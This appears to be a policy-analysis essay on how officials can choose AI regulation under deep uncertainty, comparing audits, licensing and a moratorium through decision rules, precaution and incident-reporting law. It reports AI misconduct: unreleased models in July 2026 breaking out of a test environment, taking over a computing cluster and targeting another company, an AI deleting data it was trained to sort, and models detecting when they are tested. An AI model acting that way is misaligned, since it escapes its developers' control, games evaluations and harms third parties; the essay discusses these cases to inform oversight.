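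In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others worry about much more advanced systems. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might want scientists to take more care before publishing AI research that others could misuse. The first group would be thinking of fraud and disinformation, and the second of someone openly publishing a far more powerful system in the future.

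Stix and Maas support this with historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy. These cases are suggestive, but the opponents of missile defences may have succeeded for other reasons, such as the cost of the defences.

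Sunstein's examples mostly concern values, which people may never agree about. The AI camps disagree largely about facts, and events may settle some of those disagreements. Stix and Maas therefore call such an agreement a "stopgap". They add that agreeing quickly on one policy could end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a different policy.

### The joint statement of November 2025

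In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop on AI. Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, attended with Sayash Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a draft based on conversations with both camps, and the others rewrote it several times until it represented their views. *Asterisk* magazine published this joint statement by Kapoor and colleagues on 12 November 2025.

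The signatories also agreed on several forecasts. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They thought a single AI system might beat the best humans on nearly all the standard tests of the time by 2027 or 2028, but that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI, meaning AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply, probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. They also agreed that if it arrived within ten years, AI would no longer be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would then have failed.

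Most of these agreements lead directly to a disagreement:

| Subject | What both camps accept | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | AI will soon match experts on most existing tests. | How much this tells us about replacing people in real jobs |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other controls would hold a strong AGI |
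| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. | Whether people might hand over such decisions later, as the *AI 2027* forecasters think possible |
| Automated AI research | Rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous. | Whether automated research would produce it |

The signatories wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test systems during and at the end of training. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They thought it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because this brings benefits and helps defenders prepare for cyber-attacks. They did not propose a licensing requirement or a limit on AI's capabilities.

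They would have found it much harder to agree on a forecast halfway between their own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each camp has a coherent picture of how technology changes society, and that someone who mixes the two risks contradicting themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs. They also expect even the easy measures to be very difficult in practice, and see little hope for more radical ones if governments can't manage these.

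### Which shared forecasts are under strain

Two of the shared forecasts have become harder to defend. The signatories expected that, until strong AGI arrived, AI would mostly be a tool and would not operate autonomously for long periods. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science independently.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that bears on both. In July 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters, and one of their targets was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The word "tool" doesn't fit systems that organise a break-in. The incident shows that the models could carry out a complicated plan that their developers didn't want, though not that they could have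 pursued a useful project for weeks.

The other result comes from Anthropic. Its models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The comparison was small, Anthropic was testing its own products, and the result is little evidence of whether AI could choose a worthwhile problem without help. Still, proposing and testing hypotheses is a large part of science, and the signatories had given AI until at least 2029.

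A third shared forecast has held up better. The signatories expected automating parts of AI research to speed up progress, but not dramatically. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration.

If the signatories were too cautious about AI, that wouldn't count against audits, because audits are the best option in the first table however likely the extreme future becomes. But it would weaken any argument that the shared measures are enough for now if that argument assumes nothing drastic will happen before 2029.

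### Searching for futures in which a policy fails

A table with two columns leaves out most of what could happen. In the early 1990s, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, analysts at the research organisation RAND, were working on problems that nobody could forecast well. Lempert and Popper recall that these included climate change and the move of eastern European countries from communism to market economies. Their work led to robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Analysts who use it begin with a proposed policy and look for the conditions in which it would fail:

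1. Write down the policy, its aims and the things that nobody knows.
2. Run a computer model thousands or even millions of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
3. Find out what the futures in which the policy fails have in common.
4. Change the policy to deal with those futures, and test it again.

In slides on the method, Lempert gives the example of a transport plan for the Sacramento region in California. The planners wanted to make travel easier and fairer while meeting strict greenhouse gas targets. An algorithm searched the results for the conditions in which their plan would miss its aims.

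To count as robust under this method, a policy has to do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a very wide range of futures. This is a weaker standard than dominance, which requires a policy to beat every alternative in every future.

An analyst could test the audit rule this way by varying how skilled the auditors are, how often developers change their models and how honest the developers are. If most failures occur when auditors visit once a year and developers release a new model every month, the government could instead require an audit whenever a developer trains a substantially more capable model. The analyst could then test the revised rule.

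Planners can use decades of data to model how people travel, but nobody has a comparable model of how an audit changes the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Running a bad model many times doesn't fix it, though it can reveal which assumptions matter most. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for more modelling of this kind and describes the AI scenarios produced so far as much more illustrative than comprehensive.

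The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used expert judgement instead of a computer model. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, the researchers test policies against five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** progress slows, and AI spreads widely.
- **Big AI:** a few companies come to dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to cooperate.
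- **Takeoff:** AI systems automate their own improvement.

The researchers began with more than forty policies and kept twenty. Evaluators judged how urgent each policy was, how hard it would be to adopt and carry out, and how well it would work in each scenario. They also stated how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their top ten. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario, the researchers flagged the policy as potentially controversial.

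One of the twenty policies is a single set of financial rules that would let investors' money move freely between EU countries. CFG consider it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, and useful but less urgent in Plateau. They also rate it as politically difficult. Europeans had been discussing the underlying problem long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Half of the twenty policies reach well beyond AI. Measures like these remain useful across scenarios partly because they have little to do with the differences between them.

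Another policy on the list is a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed European institution with enough computing power to train frontier models and study safety. Someone who believes *AI 2027* might see it as one more competitor in a dangerous race. CFG judged the policies mainly by whether they strengthen Europe's position, and someone whose main aim is to avoid losing control of AI could give the same policy a very different score. A policy that one group of evaluators finds robust in five scenarios may not be a shared measure, because no one has asked the people who believe in those scenarios whether they support it.

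### The American low-regret list

Fist, Khan and colleagues published their report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in August 2026. The month before, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The report doesn't recommend slowing AI research now. It contains 23 measures that are meant to satisfy five criteria. A measure should:

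- concern only those development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator whose powers somebody is likely to misuse.

Under the third criterion, a measure should score well in the ordinary column, or at least not badly. One of the measures would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress team argue that this would help the government understand and reduce a variety of AI risks even if nobody ever fully automates AI research. *Radical Optionality* also supports such spending, on the grounds that governments take a long time to build this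 kind of expertise.

Other measures on the list are more disputable. The team want stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and enough electricity to keep the United States ahead. They argue that a lead would give the country more time to manage the risks. Someone who thinks American companies will use that lead to build superintelligence sooner would put a minus sign in the extreme column. These measures are low-regret only for people who expect the leader to use the extra time carefully.

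Politicians may also disagree about a measure that suits every forecast, and it may fail because one party dislikes regulation. When the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought experts together in January 2026 to discuss "no-regrets" actions, the policymakers included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), looks for agreement on aims. It argues that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their own lives while living alongside it, and if rival powers remain stable enough to make this possible. According to Yuan's (2026) summary for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the paper finds that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they lose the ability to determine their own course.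 That is probably true, and it could be a good reason to start talks. But each government might think that building superintelligence first is the best way to protect its freedom, so the shared aim doesn't yet give officials anything to enforce.

### What has become law

Some of the shared measures are already in state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the April 2026 Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A published framework is weaker than an independent audit because the developer writes it.

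In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and attacked other companies. The Institute for Progress team found that neither of these laws would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Both camps had wanted this kind of disclosure, since the signatories of the joint statement had written that information about safety incidents should quickly reach the public.

European law covers more, but it also has gaps. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty has important limits, and that regulators will need to interpret it in light of its purpose to keep similar incidents from going unreported. The analysis also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health website.

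Bills in the US Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and to say whether it involved a model in internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, without prompting, that they can greatly speed up AI research.

Stix and Maas warned that people might agree on "responsible AI development" but never on a particular safety test. "Incident reporting" is more specific, but it still leaves open what counts as an incident, who has to report it and who may read the report. An official can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking each camp to name five events that companies should have to report, then drafting the law to cover the events that appear on both lists.

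### Weak measures, diverging reasons and missing scenarios

In the first table, audits prevent only a fifth of the loss in the extreme future, leaving a score of −800. They are worth having, but a rule that appeals to people who think the danger is imaginary will often do little to reduce it. A moratorium on building superintelligence might reduce the loss much further, but it would cause a large loss in the ordinary future, so it wouldn't appeal both to people who fear superintelligence and to people who think the danger is imaginary.

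Some shared measures are stronger than this suggests. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons would matter a great deal in the extreme future and has few drawbacks in the ordinary one. Audits can also produce evidence that changes people's forecasts, a benefit the table leaves out. The signatories of the joint statement are working on measurements that would help show which of their two futures is approaching. The risk is that a government passes the easy measures and tells the public it has dealt with superintelligence.

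The camps may also disagree about how to enforce an audit law they both supported, because they supported it for different reasons. Suppose the government can afford twenty auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does its harm when people deploy it, so they might send most of the auditors to hospitals and banks. The *AI 2027* forecasters would want them inside the AI companies, watching models that nobody outside has used. Either camp could feel cheated by how the agency carries out the law. Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle because nobody has worked out in advance where they will break. Legislators could reduce the problem by stating in the law how the agency should divide its auditors' time.

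The result also depends on which futures the official puts in the table. Suppose a third group expects AI to cure several major diseases soon and thinks audits would delay the cures by a few months. In that future, audits score 50 units less than doing nothing, so they no longer dominate. Someone who gave the extreme future no weight would then prefer audits only if the probability of the third future were below about 4%. None of the people who signed the joint statement held this view. The group might be wrong about the cures or the length of the delay, but the official can't find that out by excluding them. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends that experts, officials and the public work out robust policies together. This makes it more likely that someone will point out a future missing from the table.

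The Institute for Progress team's fifth criterion points to another future, in which a government uses its new powers over AI companies to punish its critics. None of CFG's five scenarios centres on this possibility. The risk matters more for a rule that lets an official decide who may build a model than for one that makes companies publish information.

The official can now consider the parts of the licence separately. A licensing law might require developers to admit auditors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and might also let the government refuse permission to build a model. The three duties could pass as a separate law, because people who hold either forecast have reasons to want them. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect the power to refuse permission to do harm in the ordinary future.

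## Deciding on costly measures when agreement runs out

Someone who fears superintelligence can support audits and still think they leave far too much danger. Suppose the official receives a second proposal, for a moratorium that forbids anyone to train an AI more capable than today's best. In the ordinary future it scores −50, because people lose useful products that would have done little harm. In the extreme future it scores −200, because it prevents most of the disaster, but one developer breaks the rules and does serious damage before inspectors stop the project. The other two rows are the same as before:

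| Option | Ordinary future | Extreme future |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | −1000 |
| Audits and incident reporting | +2 | −800 |
| Moratorium | −50 | −200 |

No option is best in both columns, so dominance can't settle the choice. If p is the probability of the extreme future, the expected score is 2(1 − p) − 800p for audits and −50(1 − p) − 200p for the moratorium. The moratorium does better when 600p is greater than 52(1 − p), or when p is above about 8%. Expert estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more.

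The official could also use a rule that needs no probabilities. Under maximin, they choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Measure of each option | No action | Audits | Moratorium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score if p is 3% | −30 | −22 | −54.5 | Audits |
| Expected score if p is 12% | −120 | −94 | −68 | Moratorium |
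| Worst score (maximin) | −1000 | −800 | −200 | Moratorium |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 800 | 600 | 52 | Moratorium |

Under the last two rules, the moratorium wins even if the extreme future has a probability of one in a billion. So two officials who agree on every score and both give the extreme future a 3% probability can still disagree about the moratorium because one uses expected scores and the other uses maximin, and better forecasts wouldn't end that disagreement.

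The choice also depends on the scores. If developers in other countries ignored the moratorium, so that it scored −700 in the extreme future, it would beat audits on expected score only if p were above about 34%. It would still win under maximin, because −700 is better than the audits' −800. If the moratorium drove research into secret laboratories and scored −900, audits would win under all three rules.

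### What each rule leaves out

Someone who follows maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. A person following maximin takes the first option, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6. That looks absurd if they know the chance of 15 is 99%.

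Economists made a similar complaint about the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin in his theory of justice. They said that only people infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers that this complaint assumes people can assign probabilities, but the rule is meant for cases where they can't. He accepts that the complaint has some force if an official knows that the probability of disaster lies between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%.

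Sunstein also worries about how a society following maximin would spend its money. It might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and a thousand lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening, all expensive to eliminate. If it starts with the catastrophes, it may have no money left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

Minimax regret gives some weight to lost benefits. If AI does cure several major diseases, as one group expects, doing nothing might score +1000, audits +950 and the moratorium 0. The largest regret would then be 1000 for the moratorium and still 600 for audits, so minimax regret would favour audits. Maximin would still favour the moratorium, because missing out on a cure never counts as the worst result.

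The rules can even differ on which choice is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or fail, and it would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice.

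Someone can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this kind of caution even when people know the exact probabilities. For example, if the official counts every loss in the extreme future double, the moratorium beats audits when that future is more than about 4% likely, instead of 8%. The official still needs a rough probability and a reason to double the losses rather than triple them.

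### The precautionary principle

Officials who want to act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry"), which has weak and strong forms.

The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, contains a well-known weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Opponents of the moratorium can accept this and still say that a moratorium isn't cost-effective.

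In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference wrote a stronger form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, this would require a company to show that its next model was safe before training it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* traces the strong form to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, which says that activities should not proceed when their possible harmful effects are not fully understood.

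*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find the existing versions of the precautionary principle too vague to guide decisions. Sunstein has also called the weak form trivial, arguing that everybody already follows it. The history of asbestos suggests that not everybody does. People suspected that it caused lung disease long before scientists established the link, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

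The philosopher Daniel Steel examined cases that critics present as excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that governments had often not regulated at all, and that most of the regulations they did adopt were limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel's findings are good evidence that governments tend to act too late, but weaker evidence for a moratorium, which would cost far more than a label if it proved unnecessary.

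### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle precise by saying when maximin is reasonable. He imagines that you must choose between two options. With the first, you get either $100 or a bullet. With the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for another $50. Building on Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

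1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development, make the best case that AI meets the first condition. If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction reliably, an official can't use a low estimate to reject maximin. But Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of probabilities is rare, and a rough range may be enough. If good evidence put the probability of the extreme future between 1% and 5%, the official could reject the moratorium on expected scores without settling on a single number, and could likewise accept it if the range were 10% to 30%. The estimates for AI lie on both sides of the 8% threshold, and because they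 are opinions, the official can't treat the lowest and highest as limits on the true risk.

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it, because the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein doubts that even climate change does, because stabilising emissions would make energy more expensive and probably increase poverty. He adds that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Those gains would matter a lot to a mother whose child has a disease that no existing drug can treat.

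Jonathan Aldred, another defender of maximin, reads the condition differently, arguing that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, AI might meet the condition, because people who die in an extinction can't enjoy the cures. But this can't mean that no gain is worth any chance of death, since people accept a small risk of dying when they drive to the seaside for an afternoon.

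Extinction clearly meets the third condition, but the worst result of the moratorium must also be acceptable. It might not be if governments could enforce the moratorium only through constant surveillance of everyone with a powerful computer, and one of them used that surveillance to crush its opponents.

The fourth condition requires a scenario to be more than merely possible. Hopster, who writes about precaution and climate uncertainty, says scholars seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic threat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper in favour of an international duty to regulate AI, concedes that self-improving AI might run into diminishing returns before any sudden leap in intelligence, but argues that prudent people can't rule the leap out. Being unable to rule it out isn't enough for Gardiner. The official has to look for evidence about the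 steps in the scenario, such as whether AI systems exceed their instructions and whether developers can correct this.

The first and fourth conditions are in tension, because someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Sunstein takes Gardiner to mean that people can sometimes know an outcome is extremely unlikely even if they can't estimate its probability in other cases. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by asking, for example, whether the theory behind it is coherent and whether anything similar has happened before.

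By these conditions, Gardiner's argument doesn't support a moratorium on all new AI. It better supports a narrower ban on systems that could speed up their own development, if people could still improve medical AI and most other products. Even then, supporters would have to show that the ban preserves most of the benefits.

Gardiner thought his principle worked well for genetically modified crops as well as climate change, but Sunstein now finds the crops example badly out of date, which is a reason to apply the principle with care. *There is no core to precaution* disputes the attempt to capture precaution in one rule. It argues that a handful of different practices in navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

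### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Both regulation and inaction create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids both. For example, the moratorium might prevent the development of an AI that would have stopped a pandemic, or give the lead to a country that cares less about safety, so the strong principle would forbid adopting the moratorium as well as rejecting it.

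Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a version of the principle that few people hold. His objection works only if the principle applies to any risk, however small, and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm. In many past cases, such as asbestos, the risks were also far from equal, because a restriction would have cost some money and many people died without one.

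This defends the principle well in general, but it helps less with AI. A pandemic that AI could have stopped would also be severe, so supporters of the moratorium can't dismiss that scenario as too small to count. To pass the test of opposite possibilities, they have to show that their own scenario has better support.

In 2024 Sunstein wrote that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he mentioned AI as a possible case. He advises officials to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by preventing it. Officials can often give rough answers without knowing any probabilities.

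### A maximin argument for regulating AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI directly. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the website Lawfare, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's attack on risk estimates. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also cites a survey in which most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10% to human extinction or something equally bad. His argument goes roughly as follows:

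1. Nobody can calculate the costs and benefits of AI precisely.
2. AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe.
3. In such a situation, a government should choose the policy with the best worst case.
4. Regulation that reduces the risk has a better worst case than waiting.

Tokson argues that experts can base their estimates on evidence, such as tasks where machines already outperform people, systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and animals that people have driven extinct. In one of his examples, developers trained an AI to sort data quickly, and it deleted the data. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results, though the answer can be badly wrong if the steps' probabilities depend on each other.

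These cases make the threat more realistic, but the maximin step could justify stronger measures than Tokson wants. He supports California's SB 1047, a proposed law that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, and calls it a small step in the right direction. Yet someone who strictly followed maximin would reject a small step whenever a moratorium had a better worst case. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if its costs to innovation probably outweighed the harms of AI. That is sensible, but it requires weighing likely costs against likely benefits, which is not part of maximin.

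The official's licence raises the same difficulty. Suppose it scores −10 in the ordinary future and −500 in the extreme one. On expected scores, it is the best of the four options if the probability of the extreme future is between about 4% and 12%. Maximin, however, ranks the moratorium above it. Someone who prefers a moderate licence to both audits and a moratorium therefore can't rely on maximin and probably needs at least a rough idea of the probability.

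The philosopher Huw Price has a principle that does use probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Price applies this to the burden of proof. Courts make the prosecution prove its case because they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Price similarly puts the heavier burden on people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction, because wrongly dismissing it would be an enormous mistake.

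Price uses commercial aviation as a rough guide to what risk might be acceptable. He estimates that it has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and treats this rate as a very crude upper limit for a technology that threatens the human species. But his principle is about which risks deserve attention, and it can't show how much to give up to reduce them. In the table, if p were one in ten million, the moratorium would, compared with audits, save an expected 0.00006 units in the extreme future and lose about 52 in the ordinary one. To justify the moratorium, the official would have to put a much larger number on extinction.

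### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists. If God does exist, they gain heaven, and if not, they lose only the time and money they spent on worship. Because the reward is infinite, it outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely it is that God exists.

*Pascal's mugging* gets a similar result without infinity. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to torture a million billion people unless you give him your wallet. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he can do it, the expected number of victims is a thousand, so if you follow expected value you should hand over the wallet. If you refuse, he can name a bigger number.

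In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in the movement to prevent extinction from AI. Some people count everyone who might ever live, so they give extinction an almost unlimited negative value. If the official similarly multiplies all the scores in the table's extreme column by a million, the moratorium beats audits whenever p is above about one in 11.5 million.

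Most people who worry about AI don't need numbers like that. Price says the comparison with Pascal's mugging is beside the point because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defends the claim that superintelligence is an existential risk. It also denies, in a footnote, that its argument is like Pascal's, and says that by a "nonzero" probability it does not mean a very small one. At a probability of 12%, the moratorium beats audits in the original table, even without counting future generations.

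To distinguish a scenario from Pascal's mugging, a person needs evidence about it, not just a higher stated probability. The mugger threatens to torture people unless you pay, and he can raise the number of victims without giving you any reason to believe him. You also have no better reason to think he will torture them if you refuse than if you pay. A claim that AI will escape human control depends on steps that people can investigate, and what they find may make the claim more or less likely. Similarly, a hospital can learn about the local power supply before deciding whether to buy a backup generator, even though it may never have a long power cut. An official who dismisses superintelligence as a Pascal's mugging has to explain why none of the evidence about AI counts.

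Some sceptics argue that the probability is close to zero. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against the habit of giving every imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance. The chance that 20 coins all land on heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay argues that probabilities in large, complicated systems often approach 0 or 1 in the same way. It adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions slowed down long before they produced anything like a superintelligence.

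The essay is right that nobody has to start at 1%, but the coin example doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. The probability in that example shrinks quickly because each toss is independent, whereas the steps towards an AI disaster may be connected. Even if probabilities in large systems approach either 0 or 1, we still need evidence about AI to know which.

### The parallel in climate economics

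Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the "dismal theorem". He showed that, under certain assumptions, a cost-benefit analysis of climate change gives an infinite answer, which implies that society should be willing to give up almost anything to protect the future.

The theorem depends on how fast probability falls as harm grows. Suppose we rank possible climate disasters from least to most severe, and each is half as likely as the one before but four times as bad. Each then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If each were only a tenth as likely as the one before, each would add less than the one before, and the total would be finite. A distribution has a "fat tail" if the probability of extreme results falls slowly. Weitzman argued that our uncertainty about how strongly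 the climate responds to greenhouse gases creates such a tail.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm has a limit, ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a finite answer. He also objected that Weitzman's assumptions imply that society would be willing to spend almost everything to prevent a tiny chance of a deadly asteroid impact, which is not how people behave.

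Weitzman argued that a precise-looking cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on how the analyst treats the extreme cases. He didn't think that society should spend an infinite amount. The moratorium analysis has the same problem. An official who scores extinction at −1000 gets a threshold of 8%, and one who adds several zeros to that score gets a threshold near 0%. Since nobody can measure the right score, the official should publish the thresholds for several scores. Climate scientists can use temperature records to study part of the tail, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

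### Restricting freedom on disputed beliefs

Whichever rule the official uses, they have to justify the decision to people who reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a principle of liberal democracy, under which a government may not restrict its citizens because of a contested belief if someone could reasonably disagree with it. They think the belief that AI threatens human existence is contested in this way, because they consider the probability estimates unfounded. A moratorium would restrict people because of that belief, so by this principle a government shouldn't impose one.

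The argument is strongest when the costs fall unevenly. A ban on openly released AI models would hurt a small company that builds its products on them. The government would be asking the company to make a sacrifice to prevent something its owner may reasonably consider fantasy.

Tokson replies that taking the principle seriously would invalidate a massive number of existing laws. Governments set minimum wages, for example, even though reasonable economists disagree about whether these destroy jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments need stronger justification for costlier restrictions, and they say that explanation matters more when policies are costly. But then the principle no longer rules out every restriction that rests on a disputed belief, and officials have to judge how strong the evidence is for each one.

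Another reply is that permitting a risky activity also affects people without their consent. Suppose a woman reasonably believes that a company's next AI model might kill her. If the government lets the company train it, she has to live with a danger she never agreed to. Liberals have long accepted that a state may restrict one person's freedom to prevent harm to others, and some philosophers extend this to severe harm whose probability nobody knows. Simon Caney makes a similar argument about climate change, where the people who gain from the risk are mostly not those who would suffer.

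This reply can't justify every restriction someone wants out of fear. Even if a man sincerely believes his neighbour's wireless router is poisoning him, the state should let the neighbour keep it. The woman's case is stronger only if better evidence supports her fear, so this argument also depends on Gardiner's fourth condition.

But the reply does show that allowing development isn't neutral. A moratorium limits the company's freedom because of a belief that the company can reasonably reject, while allowing development exposes the woman to a risk because of a belief that she can reasonably reject, namely that the danger is too small to matter. An official who recommends the licence should be able to tell a company that doesn't get one which step towards disaster its model might have made possible, and to tell the woman why the government let other companies go ahead.

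## Acting now or waiting for evidence

An official who finds too little evidence for the moratorium today could look again next year. Waiting will spare the public the harm of an unnecessary moratorium if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but a moratorium adopted later will do no good if a superintelligence has already escaped.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and people now call it Collingridge's dilemma. A government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.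 By the time many people worried about exhaust fumes, whole suburbs depended on the car.

Collingridge recommended options that are easy to correct later, but both sides can use this advice. Supporters of the moratorium can argue that a government can lift a ban but can't recapture a superintelligence. Opponents can argue that bans are hard to lift in practice, because some companies and agencies come to benefit from them.

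The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Waiting may not produce the evidence needed to decide. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often detect when they are being tested, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. In 2025 several companies ran tests that neither showed that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons nor ruled it out. The companies had to decide without that evidence, and they released the models with extra safeguards.

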